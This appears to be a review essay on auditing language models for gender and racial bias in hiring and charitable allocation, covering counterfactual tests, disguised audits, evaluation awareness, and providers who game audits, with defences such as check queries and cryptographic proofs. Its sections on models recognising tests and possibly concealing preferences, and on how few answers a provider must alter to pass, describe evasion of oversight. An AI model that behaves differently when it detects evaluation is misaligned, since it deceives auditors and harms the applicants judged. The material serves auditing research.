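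Real applicants reveal who they are in several ways at once. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) tried to reproduce this with 2,484 anonymised résumés. They made versions of each résumé for two genders and six ethnic groups by adding a name and title, pronouns, an affiliation and descriptive phrases. One version might come from Mrs. Emily Walker, an "understanding" professional and "people manager", and another from Mr. Ryan Allen, a "technical" professional and "technical lead". The work history, education and skills stayed the same across versions.

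Five models estimated a salary for every version, once as an ordinary recruiter and once as a senior expert. All five gave the male versions higher estimates in both roles, by 1.0% to 2.8%. But this result alone can't show whether the models responded to the applicant's sex or to the phrases, since a technical lead may earn more than a people manager regardless of sex.

Keita and colleagues therefore separated the effect of the name, title and pronouns from that of the phrases, using 300 résumés and four models. When both versions of a résumé had the same phrases, the male name, title and pronouns raised the estimate in three of the four models when they acted as an ordinary recruiter, but in only one when they acted as a senior expert. The male-coded phrases raised it in all eight combinations of model and role. Where the researchers could detect an effect of the name, title and pronouns,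 it made up between a third and three-fifths of the whole gap.

The two experiments answer different questions. The one with the full set of cues is closer to what happens to men and women who describe themselves in stereotypical ways, though Keita and colleagues built their phrases from stereotypes and did not check them with human raters. The separated version isolates the name, title and pronouns, but some of its applicants combine a man's name with phrases more often used to describe women. Such men are less common but do exist, so the test is fair.

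The choice of output also matters. GPT-4o-mini estimated higher salaries for the male versions here, by $899 on average in its role as an ordinary recruiter, but it called back women more often than men in the study by Gao and colleagues. The two studies used different résumés and cues, which could explain some of the difference. An employer who uses the model for both salaries and callbacks would have to audit both.

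Auditors can make a test more realistic without losing control if the details they add are the same in both versions of a pair, such as the employer's actual instructions, the full job description and the usual number of interviews. Adding more cues to an applicant, by contrast, makes it harder to tell which one the model responded to. Karvonen and Marks made their prompts much more detailed while changing little more than a name and pronouns between the two candidates. An auditor who can get an employer's real prompt and a sample of recent applications can do the same, and then use a method such as FlipTest to look for differences that changing the name would miss.

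## When the model recognises the audit

A model may also recognise an unrealistic prompt as a test. Few people would send it four appeals for rent money that are identical except for the names Emily Johnson, Aisha Washington, Maria Reyes and Young Kim. A model whose training data included published bias tests might treat these four people alike and still treat real claimants unequally.

*Evaluation awareness* is a model's ability to tell that it is being tested. Discussions of it often run four claims together, although each needs its own evidence:

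1. *The test is recognisable.* Something in the prompt distinguishes it from ordinary use. To show this, it is enough that a model can sort tests from real conversations better than chance when someone asks it to.
2. *The model recognises the test.* It makes the distinction while doing the task, with nobody asking. The evidence has to come from the task itself, such as the model's written reasoning or its internal activations.
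3. *Recognition changes the answer.* The auditor has to change what the model can infer about the situation while keeping the applicants and the task the same.
4. *The model intends to conceal something.* It has a preference, and hides it because it expects someone to check. This requires evidence about the model's reasons, and the auditor also has to rule out simpler explanations, such as a habit learned from similar text.

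None of these claims implies the next. For example, a model might recognise a test and still give the same answer it would have given otherwise. A provider making its model behave differently for auditors is a separate problem, and it doesn't require the model to be aware of the audit.

### How well models detect tests

To measure how recognisable tests are, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, asked 12 models to classify 746 transcripts, of which 413 came from evaluations and 333 from real use. They scored the models by AUROC, the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real conversation. A score of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 is perfect.

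The scores ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. For each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, the newest model tested scored highest, so models released since may score higher still. The scores are averages over many kinds of test, including coding tasks and exam questions, so they don't show how often a model would spot a name swap.

Li and colleagues regard their scores as an upper bound on awareness, because a model that can't identify a test when asked is unlikely to do so unprompted. This assumes that the models answer honestly, which they did not test. The answers also depend on the question. On two sets of work tasks, GPT-5.4 almost never identified the test when asked about the interaction's motivation, but usually did when asked about its origin.

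Evidence that models detect tests unprompted is weaker. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) compared activations within each of six open-weight models on prompts that mentioned a real user and prompts that mentioned an AI evaluator. The difference gave a direction in activation space that also separated real chats from test questions, with an AUROC above 0.7 in each model's best layer.

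Yet when the models answered questions from an honesty test, at least 93.9% of each model's responses gave no verbal sign that the model had recognised the test. The strength of the internal signal hardly predicted which responses gave such a sign, and in most of the models a random direction in the activations predicted this about as well. An auditor who searches a model's reasoning for the word "test" may therefore miss recognition that the model doesn't express. A distinction in the activations also doesn't prove that the model used it in its answer.

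### Fourteen models and $10,000

*FairFund-Bench* (Lukk, 2026) tested whether how visible an audit is affects the bias it finds. Lukk wrote 75 short appeals for help with medical bills, rent or education, using 1.3 million GoFundMe campaigns as a guide to length and content. He made eight versions of each, 600 in all, using only the name to signal a man or a woman of each of four races.

Fourteen models did three tasks. They rated single appeals from 1 to 5, ranked several appeals by priority, and divided $10,000 among several claimants. Lukk presented the groups of appeals in two ways. A *transparent audit* shows near-identical cases side by side, such as one appeal under four names. A *disguised audit* spreads the contrast over varied cases, here by giving each of the four claimants a different story, so that no single prompt looks like a test.

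| Task | Result |
|---|---|
| Rating one appeal at a time | Black claimants 0.09 points above White ones, Hispanic 0.06, Asian 0.05 |
| Ranking several appeals | Asian claimants 0.067 positions below White ones; no clear gap for Hispanic or Black claimants |
| Dividing money, transparent | Average racial gap of $36 |
| Dividing money, disguised | Average racial gap of $121 |

In the transparent version, the median model split the money equally in every set that varied race or gender. Grok 4.20 was the main exception, splitting it equally in only about a third of the sets that varied race. In the disguised version, the median model split the money equally in 2% of the sets that varied race and 28% of those that varied gender. The gap between men and women rose from $25 to $102.

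These disparities are small. An equal split among four people gives each $2,500, so $121 is about 5% of a share. The models responded far more to the cause of a claimant's need. They gave $469 more on average to people whose need had an outside cause, such as a lay-off, than to people whose own choices had caused it.

Part of the increase from $36 to $121 could be noise, because both figures average the size of each model's gap and ignore its direction. If chance alone puts one unbiased model $80 in favour of White claimants and another $80 against them, the average gap is $80 rather than zero. Equal splits prevent such chance differences, but four different stories leave plenty of room for them. Lukk didn't repeat the disguised race sets with all the names drawn from one group, which would have shown how much of the increase was noise. The two averages also don't show which group gained.

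### How a disguised audit isolates the name

In a transparent set, the auditor can compare two claimants directly because their appeals are the same. If a disguised set gives them different appeals, and a woman who has lost her job gets more money than a man whose car has broken down, the auditor can't tell from that comparison alone whether the story or the gender made the difference. The auditor has to rotate names and stories over several prompts to find out.

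Suppose a model divides $10,000 between two people. The lost job adds $300 to a claimant's half, being listed first adds $100, and having a man's name adds $50. The other claimant loses the same amount each time. Four prompts cover every arrangement:

| Listed first | Listed second | Woman gets | Man gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woman, lost job | Man, broken car | $5,350 | $4,650 |
| Man, lost job | Woman, broken car | $4,550 | $5,450 |
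| Woman, broken car | Man, lost job | $4,750 | $5,250 |
| Man, broken car | Woman, lost job | $5,150 | $4,850 |
| **Average** | | **$4,950** | **$5,050** |

Across the prompts, the woman and the man each appear twice with each story and twice in each position, so the effects of story and position cancel out in the averages. The remaining $100 is the true difference between having a man's name and a woman's, even though no prompt contains two people with the same story.

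Lukk used this arrangement for gender. Covering every arrangement of four races, four stories and four positions would take many more prompts, so for race he used a *Graeco-Latin square*. This is a set of four prompts in which each race appears once with each story and once in each position. In symbols, suppose the amount a claimant receives is

m + r + s + p

where m is the average share, r is the effect of race, s of the story and p of the position. Averaged over the four prompts, every race has the same s and the same p, so subtracting one race's average from another's leaves only the difference in r.

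This method is exact only if the effects add up in this way. If being listed first helped one story more than the others, some of that advantage could be counted as part of the racial gap. Lukk shuffled the stories and races separately for each category of need, which makes it less likely that such errors always favour the same group.

A disguised audit also needs more data, because the differences between stories add variation. Lukk used 120 disguised sets for race and 60 transparent ones.

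### Ties between identical applications

Two months later, Vohra and Ravikiran tested whether the contrast between ratings and rankings also appears in hiring, lending and medical triage. For *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, they sent 40,726 requests to five newer models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. None of the 36 planned comparisons was statistically significant after correction for multiple testing.

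The two studies agree more on ratings than this suggests. The models in Vohra and Ravikiran's study rated Black job applicants 0.047 points above White ones, about half of Lukk's 0.09. The 95% interval runs from 0.002 to 0.092, so the difference would be statistically significant as a single test but not as one of 36. Vohra and Ravikiran found no ranking penalty in any of the three areas, but their direct test of whether Black applicants did better in hiring ratings than in hiring rankings was too imprecise to rule out a reversal as large as Lukk's.

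Their most useful addition is a set of controls. Lukk had found that models rarely split money equally when the claimants differed in what had caused their need, and argued that models split it equally only when the claimants differed in race or gender. But a funder might reasonably consider the cause of someone's need. A better comparison would change another detail that, like a name, shouldn't affect the decision.

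Vohra and Ravikiran therefore asked models to rank the applications in four kinds of set, with ties allowed. Some sets contained one application under four names of different races. Others contained one application under four names from the same group, each with a different hobby or neighbourhood. The disguised sets combined names of different races with applications of varying quality. The *placebo* sets looked like the disguised sets but used names from a single group.

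| Set of four | All tied | "Fairness test", multiple choice | "Fairness test", in own words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same application, different races | 100% | 100% | 89% |
| Same application, different hobbies or neighbourhoods | 100% | 100% | 89% |
| Different applications, different races | 0% | 70% | 2% |
| Different applications, one group | 0% | 74% | 5% |

The models tied every set of identical applications, including sets where the comparison concerned only hobby or neighbourhood. A tie is the right answer for four copies of one application, so it can't show that a model is hiding a racial preference.

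The experiment can't show that the models have no such preference either. They also described the hobby sets as fairness tests 89% of the time, which may be why they tied them. Identical applications and an obvious test always occur together here, so no analysis of the results can separate their effects.

Some models in Lukk's study tied claimants, although the instructions required a separate place for each person and he counted any other answer as invalid. Ties appeared in 6.8% of the transparent sets that varied race, compared with 0.06% of the disguised ones. They could reflect either a rule against ranking people by race or a reasonable objection to ranking identical appeals.

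### Why recognition was 70% by one question and 2% by another

The last two columns of the table come from two ways of asking the model what a request was for. In both cases, Vohra and Ravikiran opened a new session and showed the model a request it had already answered.

One question had five possible answers: routine processing, a test of decision quality, a test of fairness or demographic bias, synthetic data generation, and "cannot determine". The models chose the fairness test for 70% of the disguised sets and 74% of the placebo sets, where all the names came from one group and there was no demographic contrast to find. The 70% figure is therefore weak evidence that the disguise failed. Gemini 3.1 Pro chose the fairness test for 96% of single applications, where there was no other applicant to compare.

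So the 70% mostly measures how attractive that answer is when it appears in a list. The other question asked the models to explain the purpose in their own words, and only 2% of their answers about disguised sets mentioned fairness or bias. For transparent sets the figure was 89%, so the open question could detect recognition when the test was obvious.

The true rate for disguised sets probably lies between the two figures. A model may suspect a bias test without mentioning it, and Vohra and Ravikiran counted the open answers with an unvalidated keyword rule. Still, the placebo result makes 2% the more believable estimate. Neither question measured whether the model suspected a test while it was ranking the applications, because asking it afterwards about the request's purpose gives it a reason to think about tests.

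### What remains in dispute

The two studies disagree about whether disguising an audit reveals more bias, but Vohra and Ravikiran did not repeat the experiment that produced the $36 and $121 figures. They asked models to rate, rank, and make yes-or-no decisions, but not to divide money. Dollar amounts are a finer measure, because a model can give one person $100 less without changing anyone's rank.

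Their disguised sets also differed from Lukk's because they mixed applications of four levels of quality, whereas he tried to write equally deserving stories. If one candidate is clearly the best and another clearly the worst, a small preference for a name is unlikely to change the order. They checked their analysis by adding artificial gaps to the finished rankings. This shows that the analysis could find a gap of a certain size, but not that a name could have produced one.

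The rules on ties might also matter. Lukk required a strict order, and part of his ranking result may come from forcing models to choose. Vohra and Ravikiran allowed ties in every ranking, so their transparent sets gave no estimate of bias, and they couldn't calculate how much larger the bias became in the disguised sets.

They ran Lukk's appeals on their five models to see whether the materials explained the disagreement. Asian claimants ranked 0.064 positions below White ones, close to his 0.067, and Black claimants' ratings were 0.193 points higher. Both differences are in the same direction as his, but their confidence intervals include zero. Charitable appeals may bring out a bias that job applications don't, or the effects in both studies may be too small to estimate reliably.

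Lukk offers three possible explanations for the equal splits, assuming the result holds up. The models may detect the audit and respond in a socially desirable way, they may have learned to answer this kind of prompt evenly from similar tests in their training data, or they may treat identical claims equally because that is correct. Only the first involves awareness of the audit. He suggests studying a model whose whole training process is public, so researchers could look for the source of the behaviour.

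Both studies also turned off the models' reasoning wherever they could and accepted only numbers as answers, so they have no record of why a model split the money equally or tied four candidates.

### Telling the model about the test

A more direct approach is to change how much a prompt looks like a test and see whether the answer changes. Gao and Kreiss (2025), in *Measuring Bias or Measuring the Task*, did this with six open models. They described a person by a physical attribute, such as long hair or a moustache, and measured how likely the models were to use "he", "she" or "they".

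In the plainest version of one task, the model completed a sentence about the word that came to mind on hearing the attribute. Other versions asked for a "gendered pronoun" instead, put the task as a question, or did both. To compare two versions, Gao and Kreiss calculated

½ × (|change in "he"| + |change in "she"| + |change in "they"|)

using the probability of each pronoun. If "he" falls from 70% to 30% and "they" rises from 10% to 50%, while "she" stays at 20%, the score is 40%, the share of the probability that has moved.

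The average for most models was about 50%. "He" became less likely and "they" more likely, while the effect on "she" varied by model. Mentioning gender usually had more effect than adding an instruction, though Llama 3.1 8B was an exception. Gao and Kreiss also made gender more prominent in two published bias tests, which changed the bias scores significantly and sometimes reversed their direction.

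These results show that a prompt resembling a bias test can produce less stereotyped answers, but not that the models recognised a test. Gao and Kreiss acknowledge this, noting that text about gender bias may use "they" more often than other text does, and a model that has learned this pattern could reproduce it without recognising an evaluation. Asking for a gendered pronoun also changes the question, and might make even someone who had never heard of bias tests think harder about "they".

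An explicit notice changes less of the task. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) asked models for estimates that are hard to check, such as the total number of spots on all living giraffes. The user added that an estimate above a certain number would lead to a donation to a good cause, and one below it to a donation to a bad cause. The matching prompt swapped the two causes. The donation should not affect the number of spots, so the two prompts are a counterfactual pair, although they test a model's moral preferences rather than its treatment of a group.

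If p is the share of estimates that land on the side of the good cause, the bias score is

2 × (p − 0.5)

A model that ignores the donation scores 0, and one that always helps the good cause scores 1. Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored about 0.8, which means roughly 90% of their estimates favoured the good cause. GPT-5.6 scored 0.16.

The researchers then added a sentence at the start of the prompt saying that it was part of an evaluation of the model's behaviour. This notice reduced the bias in almost every model they tried. It brought the bias close to zero in Claude Opus 4.7 and below zero in Gemini 3.1 Pro, whose estimates now slightly favoured the bad cause. The models also mentioned testing more often in their reasoning.

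This is good evidence that information about a test can change an answer, because the question, the donation and the threshold stayed the same. The notice may also have acted as a reminder to be careful. But a request not to give a biased answer, which the researchers added instead of the notice, had little effect on Opus 4.7, so a reminder alone is unlikely to explain the whole change in that model.

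Betley and colleagues also conclude that hidden awareness of the test probably didn't cause the original bias. If the models had already known they were being tested, telling them so should have made no difference, but it did. The argument is reasonable but not conclusive, because a notice could turn a vague suspicion into certainty. Without the notice, most models rarely wrote about a test, though Kimi and Qwen models often did. For the other models, the researchers usually saw only summaries of the reasoning. In Claude Opus 4.8, clear signs of awareness appeared in the full reasoning in 5.1% of cases, but in the summaries in only 2.6%.

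The same notice could help settle the dispute over transparent audits if an auditor added it to half of the disguised sets. If the racial gap shrank in the sets with the notice, information about the test would be the likely reason, because the names and stories would be the same in both halves. A smaller gap would still not show that the model intended to conceal anything. A model could answer more evenly after such a notice because it weighs evidence more carefully, or because its training rewarded more even answers to that kind of text. To show concealment, the auditor would need something like reasoning in which the model plans to act on a preference once nobody is checking, and evidence that this reasoning affects its decisions.

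### Formats that change the result

An audit's format can also change the result even when the model doesn't recognise the audit. Lukk compares eight earlier audits, some of which found that models favoured women and minorities while others found the opposite. His clearest example is a 2024 study of GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 70B by Nghiem and colleagues. When these models chose from several job candidates, they preferred those with female names. When they suggested a salary for one candidate at a time, they suggested less for women.

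Format can't explain all the contradictions. In four of the eight audits, models rated one candidate at a time. One of these audits found favouritism towards women and minorities, while the other three found discrimination against them. The four used different models, résumés and cues, any of which could explain the disagreement.

*Bias Audits Detect Bias but Disagree on Ranking* (2026) runs ten published bias tests on the same ten models, so differences in which models were tested cannot explain conflicting results. The tests consistently detected bias, but their rankings of the most biased models matched no more than chance would predict. Models tended to favour women when a test forced a choice, and to reproduce stereotypes when a test examined the text they generated. The models were similar to one another, which makes any ranking unreliable, but a buyer who picks the model with the best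 score on one fairness test may still be picking almost at random.

Rozado's *Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions* gives a simple example of how format matters by comparing paired and single résumés. For the paired test, Rozado gave 22 models, mostly from 2024 and early 2025, a job description and two different résumés for the same profession, one with a man's name and the other with a woman's. He then swapped the names and asked again in a new session. Across 70 professions, the models chose the woman 56.9% of the time, and every model showed a significant preference for women. Adding a line that stated each candidate's gender raised the figure to 58.9%.

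When the models instead rated each résumé alone from 1 to 10, women's ratings were only 0.09 standard deviations higher. No single model showed a significant difference after correction.

A model can show this pattern without recognising the audit. Suppose it slightly prefers a woman's name and values two equally good résumés at 8.04 for the woman and 8.00 for the man. Whole-number ratings round both to 8 and hide the preference, but in a forced choice the model picks the woman every time. Forced choices can also create differences that disappear when models may declare a tie, as Chen and Xiao found.

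Forcing a choice also gives the order of the list more influence. Rozado's 22 models chose the first résumé 63.5% of the time, a stronger preference than the one for women, and 21 of them favoured it. Labels had some effect too, with the models choosing "Candidate A" over "Candidate B" 52.3% of the time when he used those labels instead of names.

Rozado tested both orders of the man's and woman's names, so the preference for the first résumé couldn't produce the preference for women. An auditor who always listed the man first would probably have reported the opposite bias. The odds were 1.74 to 1 for choosing the first résumé over the second and 1.32 to 1 for choosing the woman over the man. If the two preferences act independently, a man listed first would be chosen with odds of about 1.74 ÷ 1.32 = 1.32, or 57% of the time, and a woman listed first with odds of about 1.74 × 1.32 = 2.30,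 or 70% of the time.

Vohra and Ravikiran found a smaller effect of order in newer models. Being first in a disguised set of four improved a candidate's rank by 0.11 positions, or 0.094 standard deviations. The largest difference between demographic groups was 0.049 standard deviations, but the estimates are too imprecise to show that order mattered more than demographic group.

When reasoning was turned on for two models, the advantage of Black applicants in hiring ratings fell from 0.075 points to 0.009, while the models identified the test about as often as before. This was a small exploratory check, but it shows why an auditor shouldn't assume that a model has noticed the audit just because its results differ under different settings.

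Rotating the order removes its effect from the audit's averages, but it doesn't change the model. An employer who submits applications in the order they arrive will still give an advantage to whoever applied first.

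## When the provider games the audit

Even if a model never recognises an audit, its provider might. The provider controls the system under test and often the interface for testing it, and regulators usually have to announce an audit in advance, as Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues (2025) note in *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge*. To get a better result than its system deserves, a provider could alter the answers it gives the auditor but not those it gives customers. It could also answer honestly and replace the model after the audit. Or it could train the model on the expected test format, so that the score improves more than the behaviour.

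Altering answers for the auditor is plainly deceptive, but companies update their models for ordinary reasons, and training on bias tests can be a sincere attempt to reduce bias. A discrepancy between a model's behaviour in an audit and its later behaviour therefore doesn't prove bad faith.

### Meta and the Japanese regulators

The best-documented case concerns searches for advertisements, not a model's decisions about people. Reuters' *Meta created ‘playbook’ to fend off pressure to crack down on scammers* (2026) draws on internal company documents. In 2024, Japanese regulators were upset about scam advertisements on Facebook and Instagram, and Meta feared that Japan would force it to verify every advertiser's identity. Meta estimated that doing this worldwide would cost about $2 billion, plus up to 4.8% of its revenue. Anyone can search Meta's advertisements by keyword in its public Ad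 Library, and according to one document, the regulators were using such searches as a "simple test" of how well Meta tackled scams.

Meta's staff identified the keywords and celebrity names that people in Japan most often used to find scams in the library. They ran the same searches repeatedly and deleted advertisements that looked fraudulent. The documents describe the aim as making problematic content "not findable" for "regulators, investigators and journalists". Within a few months, staff were going days without finding any scam advertisements. Japan did not introduce the verification rule, and Meta later built keyword lists for other countries.

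Meta's spokesman denied that this was misleading, because the company removed the advertisements from its platforms as well as from the library. Users did benefit, and Meta wasn't showing regulators one set of advertisements and users another. But the search results no longer represented the advertisements as a whole. If a company cleans up whatever regulators search for, regulators learn little from a clean result about scams that use other words. Training on a known test has a similar effect, in that the improvement is real but concentrated where the auditor checks.

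### How few answers a provider has to alter

Altering answers during an audit can take very little work. Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues (2026), in *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers*, consider an audit that compares the approval rates of two groups. Write d for the gap between the true rates on the auditor's queries, ε for the largest gap that passes, and n_min for the number of queries from the smaller group. To pass, the provider must alter at least

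(|d| − ε) × n_min

answers, rounded up. The proof is short. Altering one answer changes one group's approval rate by 1 divided by that group's size. The change is largest in the smaller group, so no single alteration can narrow the gap by more than 1/n_min.

A balanced audit of 400 queries has 200 from each group, so each answer the provider alters can narrow the gap between the groups by half a percentage point. The provider must alter two answers to hide one point of the gap and 20 to hide ten points. If the smaller group supplies only 40 of the 400 queries, altering four answers can hide ten points. An auditor can therefore make manipulation harder by balancing the groups.

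The theorem concerns group approval rates, but the same arithmetic applies to counterfactual pairs. Suppose an auditor submits 200 pairs, and the model approves only the man in 14 of them and only the woman in 10. The approval rates differ by 4/200, or two points, and the provider can hide this by altering four answers. To lower the flip rate from 12% to zero, the provider would have to alter 24 answers, one for each discordant pair, because each answer belongs to only one pair. This is another reason for an auditor to report both figures.

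Pairs, however, are much easier to spot than the queries in an audit of approval rates, where every query can describe a different applicant and no single query reveals the comparison. Real applicants rarely send two applications that are identical except for the name, so the provider could find the pairs with ordinary text-matching software even if the model didn't detect them. The provider can also tell from a pair that giving the same decision twice would satisfy the auditor, without knowing the overall gap or the tolerance.

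Lukk's disguised sets avoid near-duplicates within a prompt but reuse the same stories under other names in later prompts. Auditors can make these matches harder to find by submitting the two versions of a story from separate accounts and at different times.

### Check queries

An auditor can also include some queries whose honest answers are already known, for example because the auditor has sent them through the provider's public service as an ordinary customer. If the provider alters one of these, the answers won't match. Write n for the number of queries in the audit, m for the number of altered answers and k for the number of check queries. Let q be the probability that a check query is indistinguishable from the rest. Godinot and colleagues give the probability of catching at least one alteration as

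1 − (1 − qm/n)^k

Suppose a provider alters 20 of 400 answers to hide a ten-point gap, and the auditor has 20 check queries that look like all the others, so q = 1. Each check query has a 5% chance of revealing an alteration. The chance that all 20 miss is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, so the auditor catches the provider about 64% of the time. If the provider can recognise half of the check queries, this falls to about 40%. If the provider alters only two answers, to hide a one-point gap, the auditor catches it less than 10% of the time, even when the provider can't recognise any check queries.

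The formula assumes that an honest provider's answers always match, but language models often give different answers to the same input. If a model changes its answer on 5% of reruns, an honest provider would produce at least one mismatch in 20 checks about 64% of the time. A single mismatch therefore doesn't establish manipulation, and the auditor has to compare the number of mismatches with the number expected from an honest provider.

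With 100 checks and a noise floor of 5%, an honest provider would produce ten or more mismatches less than 3% of the time. A provider that altered 20 of the 400 answers would produce that many about half the time. The direction of the mismatches provides more evidence, because alterations that hide a gap all shift the result the same way, unlike random mismatches.

Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues develop a test of this kind in *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing*, a later version of a 2023 paper. They first show that an auditor who sees only the official audit interface cannot detect a manipulation that meets the fairness threshold, no matter how many queries the auditor sends. Their method compares that interface with the service ordinary users see. It allows for some mismatches that don't come from manipulation, since the two may record things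 differently. For example, an audit interface might have a field for gender, while a résumé portal has only a first name from which the auditor must guess it.

In a simulated test of the method, the provider's model gave women favourable predictions at 0.24 times the rate for men, and the provider altered enough answers on the audit interface to pass the four-fifths rule. Cross-checking 127 of 750 queries detected the alterations 70% of the time. The auditor has to estimate independently the rate of mismatches that occur without manipulation, because a provider that supplied the estimate could set it high enough to cover its alterations.

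An auditor can also get known answers from a labelled dataset, such as a set of posts that any reasonable content moderation filter should allow. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues prove that such a dataset has to stay private, because a provider that knows the labels can choose answers that match them and still look fair. This approach suits hiring less well, because there is often no agreed right answer about whom to interview.

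### Hiding which answers the auditor reads

Godinot and colleagues also designed a protocol that prevents the provider from knowing which answers matter:

1. The auditor and the provider agree on a set of candidate cases, larger than the audit needs.
2. The provider runs its model on every case and sends the auditor a cryptographic digest of the answers. The digest doesn't reveal the answers, but it lets the auditor detect any later change to them.
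3. The auditor chooses some of the cases at random and retrieves only those answers, without the provider learning which ones.
4. The auditor calculates the gap between the groups from the retrieved answers.

The third step uses *private information retrieval*, a technique for reading one entry in a database without the owner learning which one. The auditor encrypts a list of numbers, with a 1 at the position of the wanted entry and 0s everywhere else. The provider, which cannot decrypt the list, combines it with its table of answers and returns a result that only the auditor can read. One retrieval from a one-gigabyte database took about 0.12 seconds.

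The provider has to answer many more cases than the auditor will read, commit to those answers and run the retrieval software. It doesn't have to change or reveal its model, and the auditor sees no more answers than in an ordinary audit. Few companies would volunteer for this, and the method assumes a regulator that can require it.

A dishonest provider can no longer alter only the answers that the auditor reads. To be confident of passing, it has to narrow the gap across the whole candidate set, and by more than the tolerance requires, because the auditor's random selection may show a larger gap than the full set. To pass with probability at least 1 − δ, it is enough to alter

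(|d| − ε + √(2 ln(4/δ) / n_min)) × N_min

answers, where d is now the gap in the candidate set and N_min is the size of the smaller group there. Unlike the earlier bound, this is a sufficient number, not a minimum. A provider willing to risk failing could alter fewer.

In the experiments, a simulated provider tried to hide half of its gap. On COMPAS, a dataset about reoffending in the United States, the number of alterations needed to hide the gender gap rose from 20 in an ordinary audit to 79 under the protocol. With 50 check queries, the chance of detection rose from 44% to 68%. The candidate set was twice the size of the audit, which alone would double the alterations without changing the share of answers altered. The rest of the increase, and the better detection, come from assuming that the provider removes the entire gap to be safe. If it removed only half, the checks would catch it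 about as often as in an ordinary audit, but it would pass at most about half the time.

The protocol helped much less on a hate-speech dataset where the smaller group made up 8% of the cases. Even with 50 check queries, the chance of detection was only 2.8%, up from 1.5%.

Counterfactual pairs fit this protocol poorly because the provider sees every candidate case and can find all the pairs, whichever ones the auditor later reads. But to game the audit, it would have to alter more answers than before, which gives the check queries more chances to detect the changes. A better candidate set would contain unrelated applications with names assigned at random, as in Bertrand and Mullainathan's experiment. The auditor would then compare averages, which requires many more applications but leaves the provider no near-duplicates to find.

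### Changing the model after the audit

An honest audit can become misleading if the provider later replaces the model. In *Active Fairness Auditing*, Yan and Zhang (2022) ask whether an auditor can choose queries that limit the effect of such a change. They assume the new model must give the same answers to the audited queries, because the auditor could repeat them.

Random sampling provides little protection. Suppose a group has 200 possible applicants, and the auditor tests 100 of them at random and finds that the model approves 50. The 50% estimate may be accurate that day, but the provider could then switch to a model that treats those 100 people the same way and changes its decisions for the rest. The group's approval rate would rise to 75% if the new model approved everyone else, or fall to 25% if it rejected them.

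Yan and Zhang call an audit *manipulation-proof* if no permitted change could make its estimate wrong by more than a chosen margin. If μ̂ is the reported gap, μ(h) the true gap for model h and ε the margin, this means

|μ(h) − μ̂| ≤ ε

for every model h that the provider might use and that agrees with the audited answers. An auditor can achieve this with few queries if the provider's models are simple. Suppose a lender approves everyone whose income is above some cut-off. If it rejects an applicant earning $30,000 and approves one earning $30,100, any later cut-off that agrees with these answers must lie between the two, so almost no other decision can change. Yan and Zhang's best method chooses each query in light of the earlier answers, but it takes too much computation to use on large problems.

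More flexible models remove this advantage. Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues (2024), in *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?*, prove that if a provider's models can produce any pattern of answers, no way of choosing queries does better than random sampling. The gap between two groups can be anywhere from −1 to 1, a range of width 2. If the auditor tests a share s₁ of one group and s₀ of the other, the possible gaps after a change still span

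2 − (s₁ + s₀)

Testing 10% of each group therefore leaves a range of 1.8. The team also tried 500 settings of four kinds of model on three datasets. Simple linear models left little room for change on the larger datasets, while some flexible models based on decision trees came close to the maximum.

A large language model is presumably among the more flexible models, and nobody can list every résumé it might receive. An auditor can describe the version tested on a given date but can't guarantee how a later version will behave. Repeating old queries can reveal some changes, but small differences are hard to interpret because the model's answers can vary even when the model hasn't changed.

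### Cryptographic proofs

An auditor can use cryptography to check that the provider is still using the same model. In *IMMACULATE* (Guo, Qu and colleagues, 2026), the provider publishes a cryptographic commitment to its model, which fixes the model without revealing it. The auditor then sends requests that look like any customer's, and asks for proof only after receiving the answers. Proving every answer would be too expensive, but proving a small random sample added only about 1% to the cost of running the service. In the paper's example, a provider cheats on 10% of requests, and the proofs expose only 1% of the dishonest answers they check. Auditing about 3,000 requests would still catch the provider 95% of the time.

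The method has to allow for rounding, because the same language model can produce slightly different numbers on different chips. The provider therefore proves how far its calculations were from an exact version of the model. Rounding errors are small and predictable, while a substitute model produces larger differences. Secure hardware is an alternative, but it slows the service by about 20% on Nvidia's H100 chips and isn't available on every kind of chip.

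Guo and colleagues wanted to catch providers that substitute a cheaper model to save money or that overcharge customers. They assume that a dishonest provider cheats on at least 10% of requests and can't tell which ones come from the auditor. The second assumption is less likely to hold when the auditor sends near-identical résumés, because the provider could recognize them as a test. A cryptographic proof also shows only which model produced an answer, so the auditor still has to test whether that model is fair. A model trained to do well on a particular bias test would pass the check.

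### Training on a known test format

A provider can improve a model's score on a bias test without altering any answers. In *Do Bias Benchmarks Generalise?*, Bokkahalli Satish, Henter and Székely (2025) studied how far training for such a test carries over to other tasks. They used three models that take spoken input and could respond differently to male and female voices. In one multiple-choice test, the speaker says "I walked into my kitchen", and the model chooses how the story continues. For a woman, making dinner counts as the stereotypical answer and having a beer as the anti-stereotypical one.

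Before training, Qwen2-Audio chose the anti-stereotypical answer for 43% of women's recordings and 50% of men's. Training on this test raised the figures to 99% and 100% on recordings by new speakers. The researchers then trained the original model on a different multiple-choice test, about occupations such as doctor and nurse, and gave it the first test again. The figure for men rose to 59%, but the figure for women fell to 41%. Another model, LLaMA-Omni, learned to choose the neutral answer on the occupations test, but on the first test it often answered "None of the above", which wasn't an option.

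The researchers also asked for longer answers, including career advice and a decision about promoting someone. Training on multiple-choice questions produced some of the intended changes, but these were modest and inconsistent. The experiment shows that a near-perfect score can overstate an improvement, but it did not measure how often companies train models this way.

Training on counterfactual pairs can also be a real remedy for bias. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) tests several ways of training models to respond alike when only a person's group changes. It argues that multiple-choice answers can't fully measure the result, because bias can also appear in a reply's tone, so it has three other language models judge open-ended replies and takes the median score. An auditor can similarly check whether a model has improved or only learned the test by trying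 new wording, other cues and other kinds of task. A real improvement should also appear there.

### Evidence of gaming, and defences for language models

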